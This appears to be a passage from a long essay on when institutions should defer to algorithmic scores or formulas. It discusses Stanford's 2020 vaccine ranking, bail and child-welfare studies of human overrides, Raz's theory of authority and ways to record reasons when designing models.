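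On her account, a right must protect a weighty interest, protect it better than the alternatives would, and do so without imposing too great a burden. She thinks a right to explanation meets all three conditions, and her argument applies equally to an opaque bureaucracy with no computers. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues more broadly that the public as a whole must be able to know how those who govern it use their power, and to challenge them.

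Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reply in *No right to an explanation* that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. A student whose bursary stopped because of a broken card reader may need a quick correction much more than an account of the model. This is a good objection to demanding an explanation of every decision, but it is weaker where people must learn what went wrong before they can get a correction, as with the Washington teachers.

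Not all of these claims favour contextual review. Jorgensen and Vredenburgh want people to be able to foresee how institutions will treat them, and a published formula may serve that better than an official who considers each case afresh. A student who knows that she will lose her bursary if her attendance falls below 70 per cent can plan her shifts around that rule, but she can't plan around an administrator's sense of which circumstances matter.

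### The defence of generalisation

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, defends deciding by general rules in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). One of his examples is the rule that made American airline pilots retire at 60, which grounded many fit pilots and let some unfit younger ones fly. Schauer argues that every rule produces errors of both kinds, and that this alone does not make a rule unjust or unwise.

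He also denies that officials can judge people without generalising. An administrator who expects Maya to finish because she has passed every exam relies on what students who pass exams usually do. Letting officials depart from a rule can do harm. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 8 cases out of 100. Officials with discretion correct 5 of those but make 6 new mistakes, so 9 people get the wrong answer. The rule was better, although any of the first 8 could truthfully complain that it did not fit them.

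Aristotle could accept most of this, since he held that a rule can be correct even if it states only what usually holds. Equity is for the exceptions, and an institution can limit who may make them and require written reasons. Schauer's argument also works best for a rule whose makers weighed its mistakes against its benefits. The college never weighed these for its 0.6 cut-off. It had to ask what the rule was for before it could defend Maya's loss as an acceptable result of a good rule.

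A related objection is that all evidence is statistical. We trust the witness in Thomson's example because witnesses are usually right. If this one identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time and reports a red cab, the chance that the cab was red is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

The witness has raised the probability from 60 to 86 per cent, and her report also depends on which cab hit the woman. If it had been a green cab, she would probably have reported green, whereas Red Cab's market share would have been 60 per cent whichever cab it was. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher call this property *sensitivity*. It gives "individualised" a meaning that does not require evidence to be certain, and it allows evidence to be individualised to different degrees. Maya's score would have been lower if she had attended more classes, so it depends partly on her conduct,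 though not on the reason for her absences.

Perhaps the most practical objection is that context is just missing data, so if paid work matters, the college can add a variable for it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far this can go. The study analysed more than 22,000 decisions at bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, where 21 magistrates chose between releasing a defendant on a personal bond and setting a bail amount. For each magistrate, the researchers found every small decision tree (a short flow chart of questions about the case) that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one. They then picked out the decisions that none of these trees got right, about 18 per cent of the total.

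They examined 100 of these cases by hand and traced every one to errors or omissions in the data. In some, an official had filled in the form wrongly. In others, the magistrate knew about events outside the county or details of the offence that the data did not include. For instance, two defendants faced the same class of family-assault charge, but only the one whose attack was less severe got a personal bond.

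This supports the objection up to a point. Clerks could record severity, and counties could share records, though the researchers say those would be logistically difficult to obtain. But adding variables won't correct a wrongly completed form. The researchers also learned what was missing by reading the magistrates' written reasons, so somebody had to examine the particular cases before anyone could know which variables to add. And some facts will always be too rare to have their own column. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's well-known example, a normally reliable forecast that a man will go to the cinema is wrong because he has broken his leg.

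Manchanda and colleagues treat the unpredictable cases as noise and remove them before describing each magistrate's habits. That is a reasonable way to study habits, but for the defendant in the more severe case, what they treat as noise was the reason for the decision. They find that simple trees capture at least 85 per cent of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates, but this result looks stronger than it is because the hardest cases had already been removed.

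The same study provides some of Schauer's best evidence. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way on them 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent. Unrecorded details probably explain some of the disagreement, but they can't easily explain the gap between the two figures, because one magistrate's cases also differ in unrecorded ways. For many defendants, the result seems to have depended on which magistrate was sitting, and none of the six steps provides a good reason for that.

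### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a hospital group in California, received its first doses of COVID-19 vaccine and ranked its staff to decide who should get them. Only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents, the most junior doctors, were among the first 5,000 people on the list, according to ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*. That same week, Stanford was asking residents to volunteer to work in intensive care. The list included some senior doctors who were seeing patients by video from home.

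Managers blamed "the algorithm", but it was a scoring formula whose rules and points were chosen by people, as Ross and Brodwin (2020) emphasise in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*. The AI Incident Database labels the technique as machine learning, although it also describes the system as a rules-based formula. Nobody had fitted the score to any outcome, so it was not strictly an optimised output. Managers still used it like one, by taking the highest scorers and treating the list as the decision.

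Stanford declined to discuss the formula, and most of what outsiders know comes from a schematic obtained by *MIT Technology Review*. Staff could get up to 3.48 points for age, job and state guidelines. The age points favoured people aged 65 or over and 25 or under, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) lists three measures for the job points: the prevalence of COVID-19 in the person's role and department, the percentage of tests there that were positive, and the share of all the hospital's tests that came from people in that role.

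A 29-year-old resident fell between the two age bands. Residents also had no assigned location to enter in the calculation, according to a chief resident's email, presumably because they rotate between departments. The share of tests may have hurt them too, because it reflects a group's size as well as the danger its members face. If nurses took 4,000 of 10,000 tests and residents took 500 (invented figures), their shares would be 40 and 5 per cent respectively, even if each resident ran the greater risk. It is unclear how much each of these factors hurt the residents.

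**The facts and the category.** "Role and department" was a fair stand-in for exposure among staff who stayed in one place and did their usual jobs, but it did not fit residents or doctors working from home. Checking a single resident's entry would have shown that the location was missing. Checking a senior doctor's duties might have shown that he no longer saw patients in person. Ross and Brodwin describe a 68-year-old chief clinician whose normal duties put him at high risk on paper, although he now works remotely.

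**The considerations.** Age matters a great deal to someone who may catch the virus at work, and not at all to the workplace risk of someone who never goes in. The chance of dying from an infection caught at work is

(chance of infection at work) × (chance of death once infected)

This calculation multiplies its terms, and the first term is zero for the clinician at home, so his age adds nothing. Stanford's formula added points instead, so he got points for his age wherever he worked. Fixed points cannot represent the kind of dependence between considerations that Dancy describes, in this case that the effect of the clinician's age depends on where he works.

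Multiplying the chance of infection by the chance of dying if infected does not settle who should be vaccinated first, because that also depends on what the hospital wants to prevent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the clinician has a 1 per cent chance of catching the virus outside work and a 2 per cent chance of dying if he does, while a resident has a 20 per cent chance of catching it and a 0.02 per cent chance of dying if infected. The clinician's risk of death is then five times the resident's, so a hospital that wanted only to prevent deaths among its staff could defend vaccinating him first. Ross and Brodwin report that the formula seems to have been meant to prevent deaths more than infections.

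But the state had already stated a different aim. The California Department of Public Health's *Guidelines to Californias Health Departments Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine During Phase 1A* (2020) gave health workers priority for their exposure during work, "not outside of work", and partly to keep hospitals running. It ranked individual workers by occupational exposure first and considered age only afterwards, to separate those with similar exposure. Stanford awarded points for the state guidelines, but because its method summed points, age could outweigh exposure altogether and reverse the state's order.

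Official guidance can be wrong too. Parker, Persad and Peek (2022) argue in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* that the national advisory committee broke its own ethical principles by prioritizing too broad a group of health workers. If anything, that criticism weakens the case for vaccinating doctors who were at home.

The journalist Karen Hao said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents helped design Stanford Medicine's vaccine allocation system, and that staff had no way to give feedback once the list came out. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm*, one resident said that even department chairs had no say. Mary Hawn, the chair of surgery, called the list puzzling. She knew what the people on it were doing, and she overrode it by asking them to bring a resident who was treating patients to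 take the vaccine in their place.

"An error in the algorithm" gave residents no reasons they could respond to, and Stanford did not respond when NPR (2020) asked for an explanation. The chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, wrote to residents that their apparent lack of priority "was not the intent at all". Aristotle's official would have tried to establish that intent before releasing the list, by working out what the people behind the rule would have said about this case.

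Comparing the list with its purpose would probably have caught the problem soonest, without anyone reviewing 1,300 individual files. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed staff a form asking for their job, age and level of training, and would quickly have seen how few residents qualified. Leaders also had to act on the problem once they knew about it. In a letter that Thursday, the chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, leaders had identified the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the list before releasing it on Thursday.

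Residents protested on the Friday, when vaccinations were due to begin, and Stanford dropped the formula the same evening. Andrea Henkel, one of the protesters, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that vaccination at first became first come, first served until the day's doses ran out. This system took even less account of exposure than the formula had. Stanford then set up a committee to oversee a plan that gave priority to staff in clinical settings.

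The medical centre at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had done better from the start without judging its staff one at a time. A group of doctors, administrators and ethicists put everyone who worked in COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, into the same priority group, and the centre allocated at least some appointments by lottery. Nurses and residents made up just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated. Most of the other hospitals that Hao contacted used an even simpler rule, based only on a person's department. Schauer could fairly count these as successes for generalisation. UCSF's planners had done the contextual reasoning when they wrote the rule, so they didn't need to repeat it for each employee.

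## Whether a reliable output is reason enough

Several hospitals that avoided Stanford's mistake used a simple rule and did not reconsider it for each employee. Psychologists have a broader argument for leaving a good rule alone. Since the 1950s they have compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, and the experts have usually done no better. If an official also predicts no better than the formula, checking each output against her own view of the case will tend to make her decisions worse, however careful she is.

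### Clinical and statistical prediction

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to make a forecast. In *clinical* prediction, an expert weighs the information in her head. In *statistical* prediction, a formula or table fixes how much each piece of information counts, so a clerk could do the work. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods on outcomes such as success in training, recovery from psychosis and reoffending. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

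*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, compared the predictions of formulas and experts across 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent, with the rest close to a tie. Experience did not remove the formulas' advantage. The experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which counts against the expectation that talking to the person improves the forecast.

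One likely reason is consistency. An expert may weigh the same fact differently on different days, whereas a formula can't. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, describes work on bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it applied their general habits without their variations from case to case. A second model, trained on what defendants did after release, performed better still. In simulations, it could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

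This is a strong case for using formulas to make forecasts. Most of the studies gave experts and formulas a single question whose answer researchers could later look up, so the evidence supports deferring to a formula on questions of that kind. Even if formulas do better on average, a particular formula may still forecast poorly.

### Deferring without understanding

A principle from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz would make evidence that an algorithm is reliable a reason to obey it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. He adds that the directive then replaces those reasons in your thinking instead of being weighed alongside them.

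An example shows why he makes the second claim, which sounds extreme. Suppose a hospital's rule for ordering brain scans is right about 90 patients in 100, and a junior doctor working alone is right about 75. They disagree about 25 patients, and the rule is right about 20 of those. If the doctor follows the rule only when she agrees with it, she is still right about 75. To benefit from the rule, she has to follow it even when it looks wrong to her.

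Raz discusses mistakes that a subject can spot without redoing the authority's work. If you add a long column of whole numbers and a single decimal fraction, you can tell that a whole-number total is wrong without checking the sum. Another total might be off by thousands without looking odd. Raz leaves open whether clear mistakes cancel a directive, but he points out that an exception for them would not defeat the purpose of having an authority.

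Raz was writing about people and governments. The closest equivalent here is an agency that tells its staff to follow a model, and his argument also limits what such an agency can demand. He argues that an authority should base its directives on the reasons that apply to its subjects, and that a directive replaces only the reasons it was meant to reflect. A bail score reflects the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. If the score is reliable, it can replace the judge's own estimate of that chance, but not her view of whether the defendant would lose his job after a week in jail, which the score wasn't designed to reflect.

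A judge may also not know how the model reached its score. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that this matters less than people assume. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and that they still do not fully understand lithium's effect on mood. Trials showed that such treatments worked, while plausible theories of disease have led doctors to adopt treatments that did not. London concludes that a hospital may harm its patients if it prefers an explainable model to one that someone has shown to be more accurate for the task at hand.

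Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can justifiably trust an opaque computation if they have good evidence that the process is reliable. That evidence can come from testing the program, checking that its results hold up when conditions change, reviewing its past successes and failures, and drawing on the knowledge of experts in the field. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this view to medicine in 2021. They held that a doctor is justified in believing a reliable algorithm's output, but must still deliberate about what to do for the patient.

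The argument from reliability works only if the model is reliable, and criminal justice tools are often much less reliable than lithium. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review in which pre-trial tools scored between 64 and 73 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect ranking. Given one released defendant who later misses court or is arrested and one who does neither, such a tool gives the first a higher risk score about two times in three. Setting a sensible cut-off also requires knowing whether predicted risks match actual rates, which few validation studies report.

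### When an override pays

Meehl himself described the standard exception to deference, in which a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema but that person has a broken leg. Ignoring the formula is justified in this case because the injury is certain, it almost rules out the trip, and the formula doesn't account for it.

Few of the things that make an official doubt a score are like this. A claimant's nervousness, for example, may mean very little. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1989 and concluded that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so spoil more correct predictions than they fix. Some arithmetic shows how easily this happens. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 per cent of them right, and the two kinds of error are equally bad.

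| Overrides | Errors mended | Errors created | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 100 chosen at random | 20 | 80 | 740 |
| 100 in cases where the model is wrong 70% of the time | 70 | 30 | 840 |

Overriding a model breaks even in a group of cases where the model is wrong half the time. Suppose the model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a warning sign appears in 40 per cent of its errors and 10 per cent of its correct decisions. The sign picks out 80 errors and 80 correct decisions, so overriding the model whenever it appears gains nothing. Because the model is right four times as often as it is wrong, a sign is worth acting on only if it is more than four times as common among errors as among correct decisions. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, the sign must be more than 19 times as common. Reviewers therefore need much better reasons to override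 a more accurate model.

When one kind of error is worse than the other, this break-even point moves, just as the cut-off for acting on a score does. If a missed infection is four times as bad as a needless test, a doctor should override an all-clear whenever the chance of infection exceeds 20 per cent. She can then be right to override an all-clear that is probably correct. But if many all-clears carry a risk that high, the hospital has set its cut-off in the wrong place and should move it for everyone.

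Whether overrides help therefore depends on the particular reviewers and the information they have. Researchers have studied this most closely in bail courts and child protection.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A points system recommended detention in the riskiest 16 per cent of cases and release in the rest. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

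A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure only the second. If a judge released 80 defendants in 100, they compared misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among those 80 with misconduct among the 80 whom the algorithm scored lowest for risk. A judge who was more lenient than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same way would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

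Some of the algorithm's 80 defendants were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. The city in effect assigned cases to judges at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. For any range of scores, some judges released nearly everyone. Within each range, Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate of the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everybody.

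By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden at random. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm.

This is the best field evidence for deference because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they couldn't defend an unsuccessful forecast by saying they had been pursuing another goal. The figures do depend on extending the trend lines. Without that step, the jailed defendants might all have misbehaved or all have behaved, and the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Other ways of extending the trend gave similar results, which makes the estimate more credible.

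The judges also did little contextual review. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes. So the study is strong evidence against quick overrides based on a report. It is weaker evidence about what a judge could achieve with an hour and a chance to ask questions, although judges in busy courts seldom get either.

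The better judges used the algorithm's inputs much as the others did, but they used the remaining information differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also relied too heavily on facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became less willing to release other people, although that crime was a poor reason to think the algorithm had missed something about those defendants. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

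The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best 10 per cent and let only them override. The best judges also had similar politics and years of experience to the weaker ones. The one notable difference in background was that the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment to require cash bail or release the person on a signature alone. Seeing it made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it but did not measurably change the judge's error rate.

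The trial uses random assignment to deal with selective labels. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and an unknown number of them would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Random assignment makes that number roughly the same in both groups. If the judge releases 600 of these defendants on a signature without the tool and 580 with it, the tool has led to 20 more needless orders for cash bail, whatever the unknown number is. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore measure how the tool changed the judge's errors without knowing the total number of errors.

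They also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. This does not contradict the finding about the other city, because Angelova and colleagues compared judges and algorithm at the same release rate, whereas the Wisconsin tool was harsher than the judge when they disagreed. A harsher rule will produce more needless cash bail even if it ranks defendants equally well, and a court could fix that by moving the cut-off. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge was preferable if one needless order for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was preferable, and the tool was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tried. The results come from a single judge, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their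 method, not as the trial's final findings.

Deferring to an algorithm in some cases may be easier to defend than deferring to it in all of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Ashesh Rambachan used the same bail data as Kleinberg and colleagues and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where such mistakes occurred improved decisions, but letting it decide every case did so only on some views of how bad each kind of error is.

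### Child protection and student advice

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault once caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs, often by recording a zero where there should have been a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to show that workers followed mistaken scores less often.

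The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation unless a supervisor approved an override. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that the fault had wrongly marked. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent when the true score was higher and around 30 per cent otherwise. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15 per cent in the second.

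The workers could open the records the software drew its inputs from, so they could see a family history that the score had missed. This is close to a broken-leg case, because they had a definite fact that the calculation lacked. But De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly judged the workers against the score the model *should* have displayed. Their study therefore shows that people can catch a malfunction, which is a good reason to keep them involved, but it is weaker evidence that they can improve on a properly working model.

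That ability may also fade. The workers had learned to assess reports before the tool arrived. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of the same kind of work, less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior colleagues who had worked without scores.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied whether workers made the Allegheny tool's results fairer. They compared the decisions of workers who used the tool with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child whom it rated as high-risk. They reported that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 20 points under that rule and was 9 points under the workers. Other researchers have described this as workers narrowing the gap from 20 to 9 per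 cent, which makes the hypothetical gap sound like one that existed and then shrank.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in their *Extended Analysis* after the county supplied corrected data. They reported new figures for cases where workers had a choice.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
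| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers prevented a gap that full automation would have produced, and the gap after the tool arrived was about the same as before. A more careful study by Rittenhouse and co-authors (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in both investigations and removals of children from their homes. The findings are compatible, since workers using a tool can produce smaller disparities than the workers or the tool would alone.

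An investigation can protect a child as well as burden a family, so a smaller gap is not necessarily better. The accuracy comparison does not help much either, because the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues sensibly concluded that they could no longer say which was better.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who set aside a prison record from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's present situation. The worker may have been right about the present danger to the child. But an old record might still help predict that danger, and the worker's confidence is not evidence either way.

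A trial in another American county provides much better evidence, because researchers measured harm to children without relying on the agency's own decisions. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose which reported families' scores teams of social workers could see. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Workers could ignore it, but they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose scores the teams could see, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

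The fall in injuries did not come from investigating more high-scoring children. The workers' notes suggest that the score gave them a quick summary of a family's history and left them more time to ask what had changed. They may also have considered which children an investigation would help, which a prediction of foster care does not show. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. That estimate relies on statistical modelling, because nobody could lawfully let the algorithm decide alone, and the account of how workers used the score is an interpretation of their notes. The fall in injuries, however, comes directly from the randomised comparison and is good evidence that people can benefit from a score without following it.

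The Georgia State advising trial supports a similar but weaker conclusion. Advisers in the programme that raised graduation rates received automated warnings about students and also met them in person. Schechtman, Brandon and Stafford (2025) estimate in *Discretion in the Loop* that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly targeted using information the algorithm didn't have. The trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advising, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from those interventions. Advisers who followed the warnings mechanically might have done nearly as well, or much worse.

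These studies suggest that an override is most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant information that the model lacks and the time to use it. The Allegheny workers could open the family's file, and the social workers met in teams to discuss each report. The bail judges also had additional facts, but most used them badly. Extra information is therefore not enough, and an organisation that relies on overrides needs to check whether its own staff's overrides improve decisions.

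### Accuracy and other aims

In most of these comparisons, researchers scored people and models on the model's own target variable. This is fair if predicting that variable is the whole job, as it nearly was for the bail judges, but less fair to child-protection workers. The Allegheny tool predicts events such as a child's removal from home, while the workers decide whether somebody should visit the family this week. Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring the workers on what the tool predicts to scoring a player at a game she is not playing. If a worker leaves a high-scoring family alone because an investigator visited last month, researchers may count a sensible decision as an error.

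Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the *omitted payoff* problem. It affects sentencing more than bail, as the leniency of Virginia's judges towards young defendants illustrates.

The same problem can hide a drawback of using scores. In laboratory studies that Ben Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, people who saw a risk score made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone, which favours deferring to it. In 2021 they tested whether a score also changes how much people care about risk. They had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and about granting government loans for home improvements. Both tasks require weighing risk against another concern, either the defendant's interest in freedom or the loans' purpose of helping people who need repairs.

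The scores made predictions more accurate, but they also changed how participants weighed risk against other considerations. Participants in the loan task became more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent. In the pre-trial task, participants reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent.

An accuracy test would not detect a change in how much risk an official accepts. A hypothetical official used to grant loans to applicants with up to a 40 per cent chance of defaulting, because the programme is for poor households. Once she sees an algorithm's risk scores, she starts to refuse anyone above 30 per cent. Her estimate of 35 per cent for one applicant may be more accurate than it used to be, but she now refuses a loan she would previously have granted, even though nobody in the government decided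 to make the programme stricter.

Green and Chen's participants were not officials and their decisions did not affect real applicants, so the size of the effect among working officials is uncertain. In Wisconsin, the recommendation changed the judge's decisions only slightly. But in Kentucky, recommendations made judges more lenient without changing how the state calculated risk, which shows that an output can shift policy as well as beliefs. An agency that reports better predictions should therefore also check whether its staff have started to weigh its aims differently.

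This also matters for Raz's test, because the test covers all the reasons that apply to an official, and a measure of predictive accuracy covers only some of them. If following a loan model leads to more accurate predictions of default but fewer repaired houses, the official acts better on one of her reasons and worse on another.

### What the person is owed

Even a model that fully passed Raz's test would only help the decision-maker act well on her reasons. The person affected by the decision may have separate claims, such as a claim to be heard or to know the grounds for the decision.

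Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 cases and gets 800 right by following its model. If it also gives every claimant a hearing and lets officials change the outcome, it gets 790 right, because some unfounded stories are persuasive and some honest people explain themselves badly. The office should abolish the hearings if they matter only as a way to reach correct decisions. But if claimants are owed a chance to answer, the ten extra errors must be weighed against that obligation. The people harmed by those errors, including claimants who wrongly lose money, may not think the hearings were worth it. How much accuracy an institution should give up depends on what is at stake. A person facing detention has a stronger claim to a hearing than a customer who receives an unwanted advertisement.

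The two aims conflict less often than this example suggests. The office could show a claimant her record, correct it if she proves it wrong and run the model again. She would then have a real chance to affect the decision, and no official would need to overrule the model on a hunch. The office could also publish its reasons for using the model and for setting the cut-off where it did. These steps do not require case-by-case discretion, but they would not help a claimant whose circumstances the model cannot represent.

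An override by itself doesn't give the person any of these things either. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the algorithm thousands of times, and on average their overrides led to more misconduct. They generally made these decisions before speaking to the defendant, including when they chose detention.

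## Design practices that require reasons besides the output

An organisation that wants reasons besides the output therefore has to require them as part of the work, because giving reviewers the freedom to override is not enough. It can do this before anyone builds the model, or through the design of the reviewer's screen, the order of her tasks or the records she keeps. Researchers have tested some of these practices, mostly in online experiments, but have hardly tested others.

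### Before anyone builds the model

The easiest practice is to keep a dated written record. For the clinic, the planners could write one page stating the objective (residents within a 30-minute drive), what it omits (households without a car, the landlord's plans), and which other objectives they rejected and why. The page would show the reasons they had before they knew which site would win. It would take a few hours to write and would give critics a list of omissions.

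Listing the omissions is hard because the people a decision affects are often not represented in the model. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) identify who is affected and how by borrowing the economic idea of an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on a third party. They also analyze how these effects feed back on one another. In Boston, asking who would be affected might have led planners to consider parents' childcare arrangements before the vote. The value of this analytical framework to a working planning team is still unproven.

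Coston and colleagues sketch a set of questions for teams working on predictive models, covering the task, the validity of the measures, the evidence behind each input, the population and the expected benefits. The most useful question is what the team would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future. A child-welfare agency might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares the answer it wants with the data it has. Agencies record further hotline calls for every child, but people can call when nothing is wrong, and a neglected child may prompt no call. Agencies record removals from home only for children they investigated. The team has to write down where each of these proxies is likely to fail.

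Coston and colleagues propose questions about whether a model is appropriate at all. They avoid yes-or-no checklists, which tend to imply that the organisation will deploy the model once it has ticked every box. The questions are only an outline, which they had not yet tried with practitioners, and they warn that completing it would not by itself justify using a model. A team that has already bought the software has an incentive to answer in the model's favour. Coston and colleagues suggest that an independent board could review the answers, though its members would have their own biases.

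Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate decision support?*, argue that decision support is legitimate only if the analyst's justification convinces the people it addresses and she built it by actively seeking as many and as varied counterarguments as possible, including from outsiders. Convincing people isn't enough, because by that standard the most skilful manipulator would have the most legitimate model. Seeking objections makes manipulation harder, because misleading arguments usually leave out inconvenient facts that opponents will point out. One of their examples is a RAND Corporation study from around 1970 on where to put New York's fire stations. The study succeeded technically, but disputes with politicians and trade unions drastically reduced its effect.

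They also consider the objection that nobody can say how much searching is enough. They answer that nobody can meet every possible objection, so a justification is always provisional and an analyst should aim for the best one she can achieve locally. That is reasonable as philosophy, but it doesn't tell a manager when to stop searching. They concede that a justification that answers every objection may be too long to read, and that representatives may not speak for everyone they represent.

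### Alternatives, weights and disagreement on the screen

An optimisation program usually returns one option, but analysts can also have it return the runners-up and the range of weights over which the winner stays ahead. Suppose the health authority raises its budget to £5.5 million, enough for any of the three sites, and adds households without a car to its objective. Each site's score is now

residents + *w* × households without a car

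where *w* is the number of residents who count as much as one such household.

| Weight *w* | North | Station | Harbour | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42,000 | 38,000 | 31,000 | North, Station, Harbour |
| 2.5 | 49,500 | 48,000 | 48,500 | North, Harbour, Station |
| 3 | 51,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 | Harbour, North, Station |
| 5 | 57,000 | 58,000 | 66,000 | Harbour, Station, North |

North wins if the weight is below 2.75, and Harbour wins if it is above. Planners who agree that the weight is at least 4 don't need to settle its exact value, because Harbour wins regardless. But if they set the weight to the number of people in a household, North wins for a household of two and Harbour for a household of three. They then need a reason for the weight, because the choice of site depends on it.

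Station never scores highest, so a display showing only the winners would leave it out. Yet at a weight of 2 it scores 46,000 against North's 48,000 and costs £1.3 million less. Some authorities would accept a 4 per cent lower score for that saving. However, an official who already favours Harbour can use the display to find a weight that produces it. Planners can limit this by recording a plausible range of weights before they see the scores.

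For a score about a person, the nearest equivalent is to show whether equally accurate models give that person similar scores. Coston and colleagues include this among their tests of reliability. Their example is two separately trained models that predict whether the same applicants will default on a loan.

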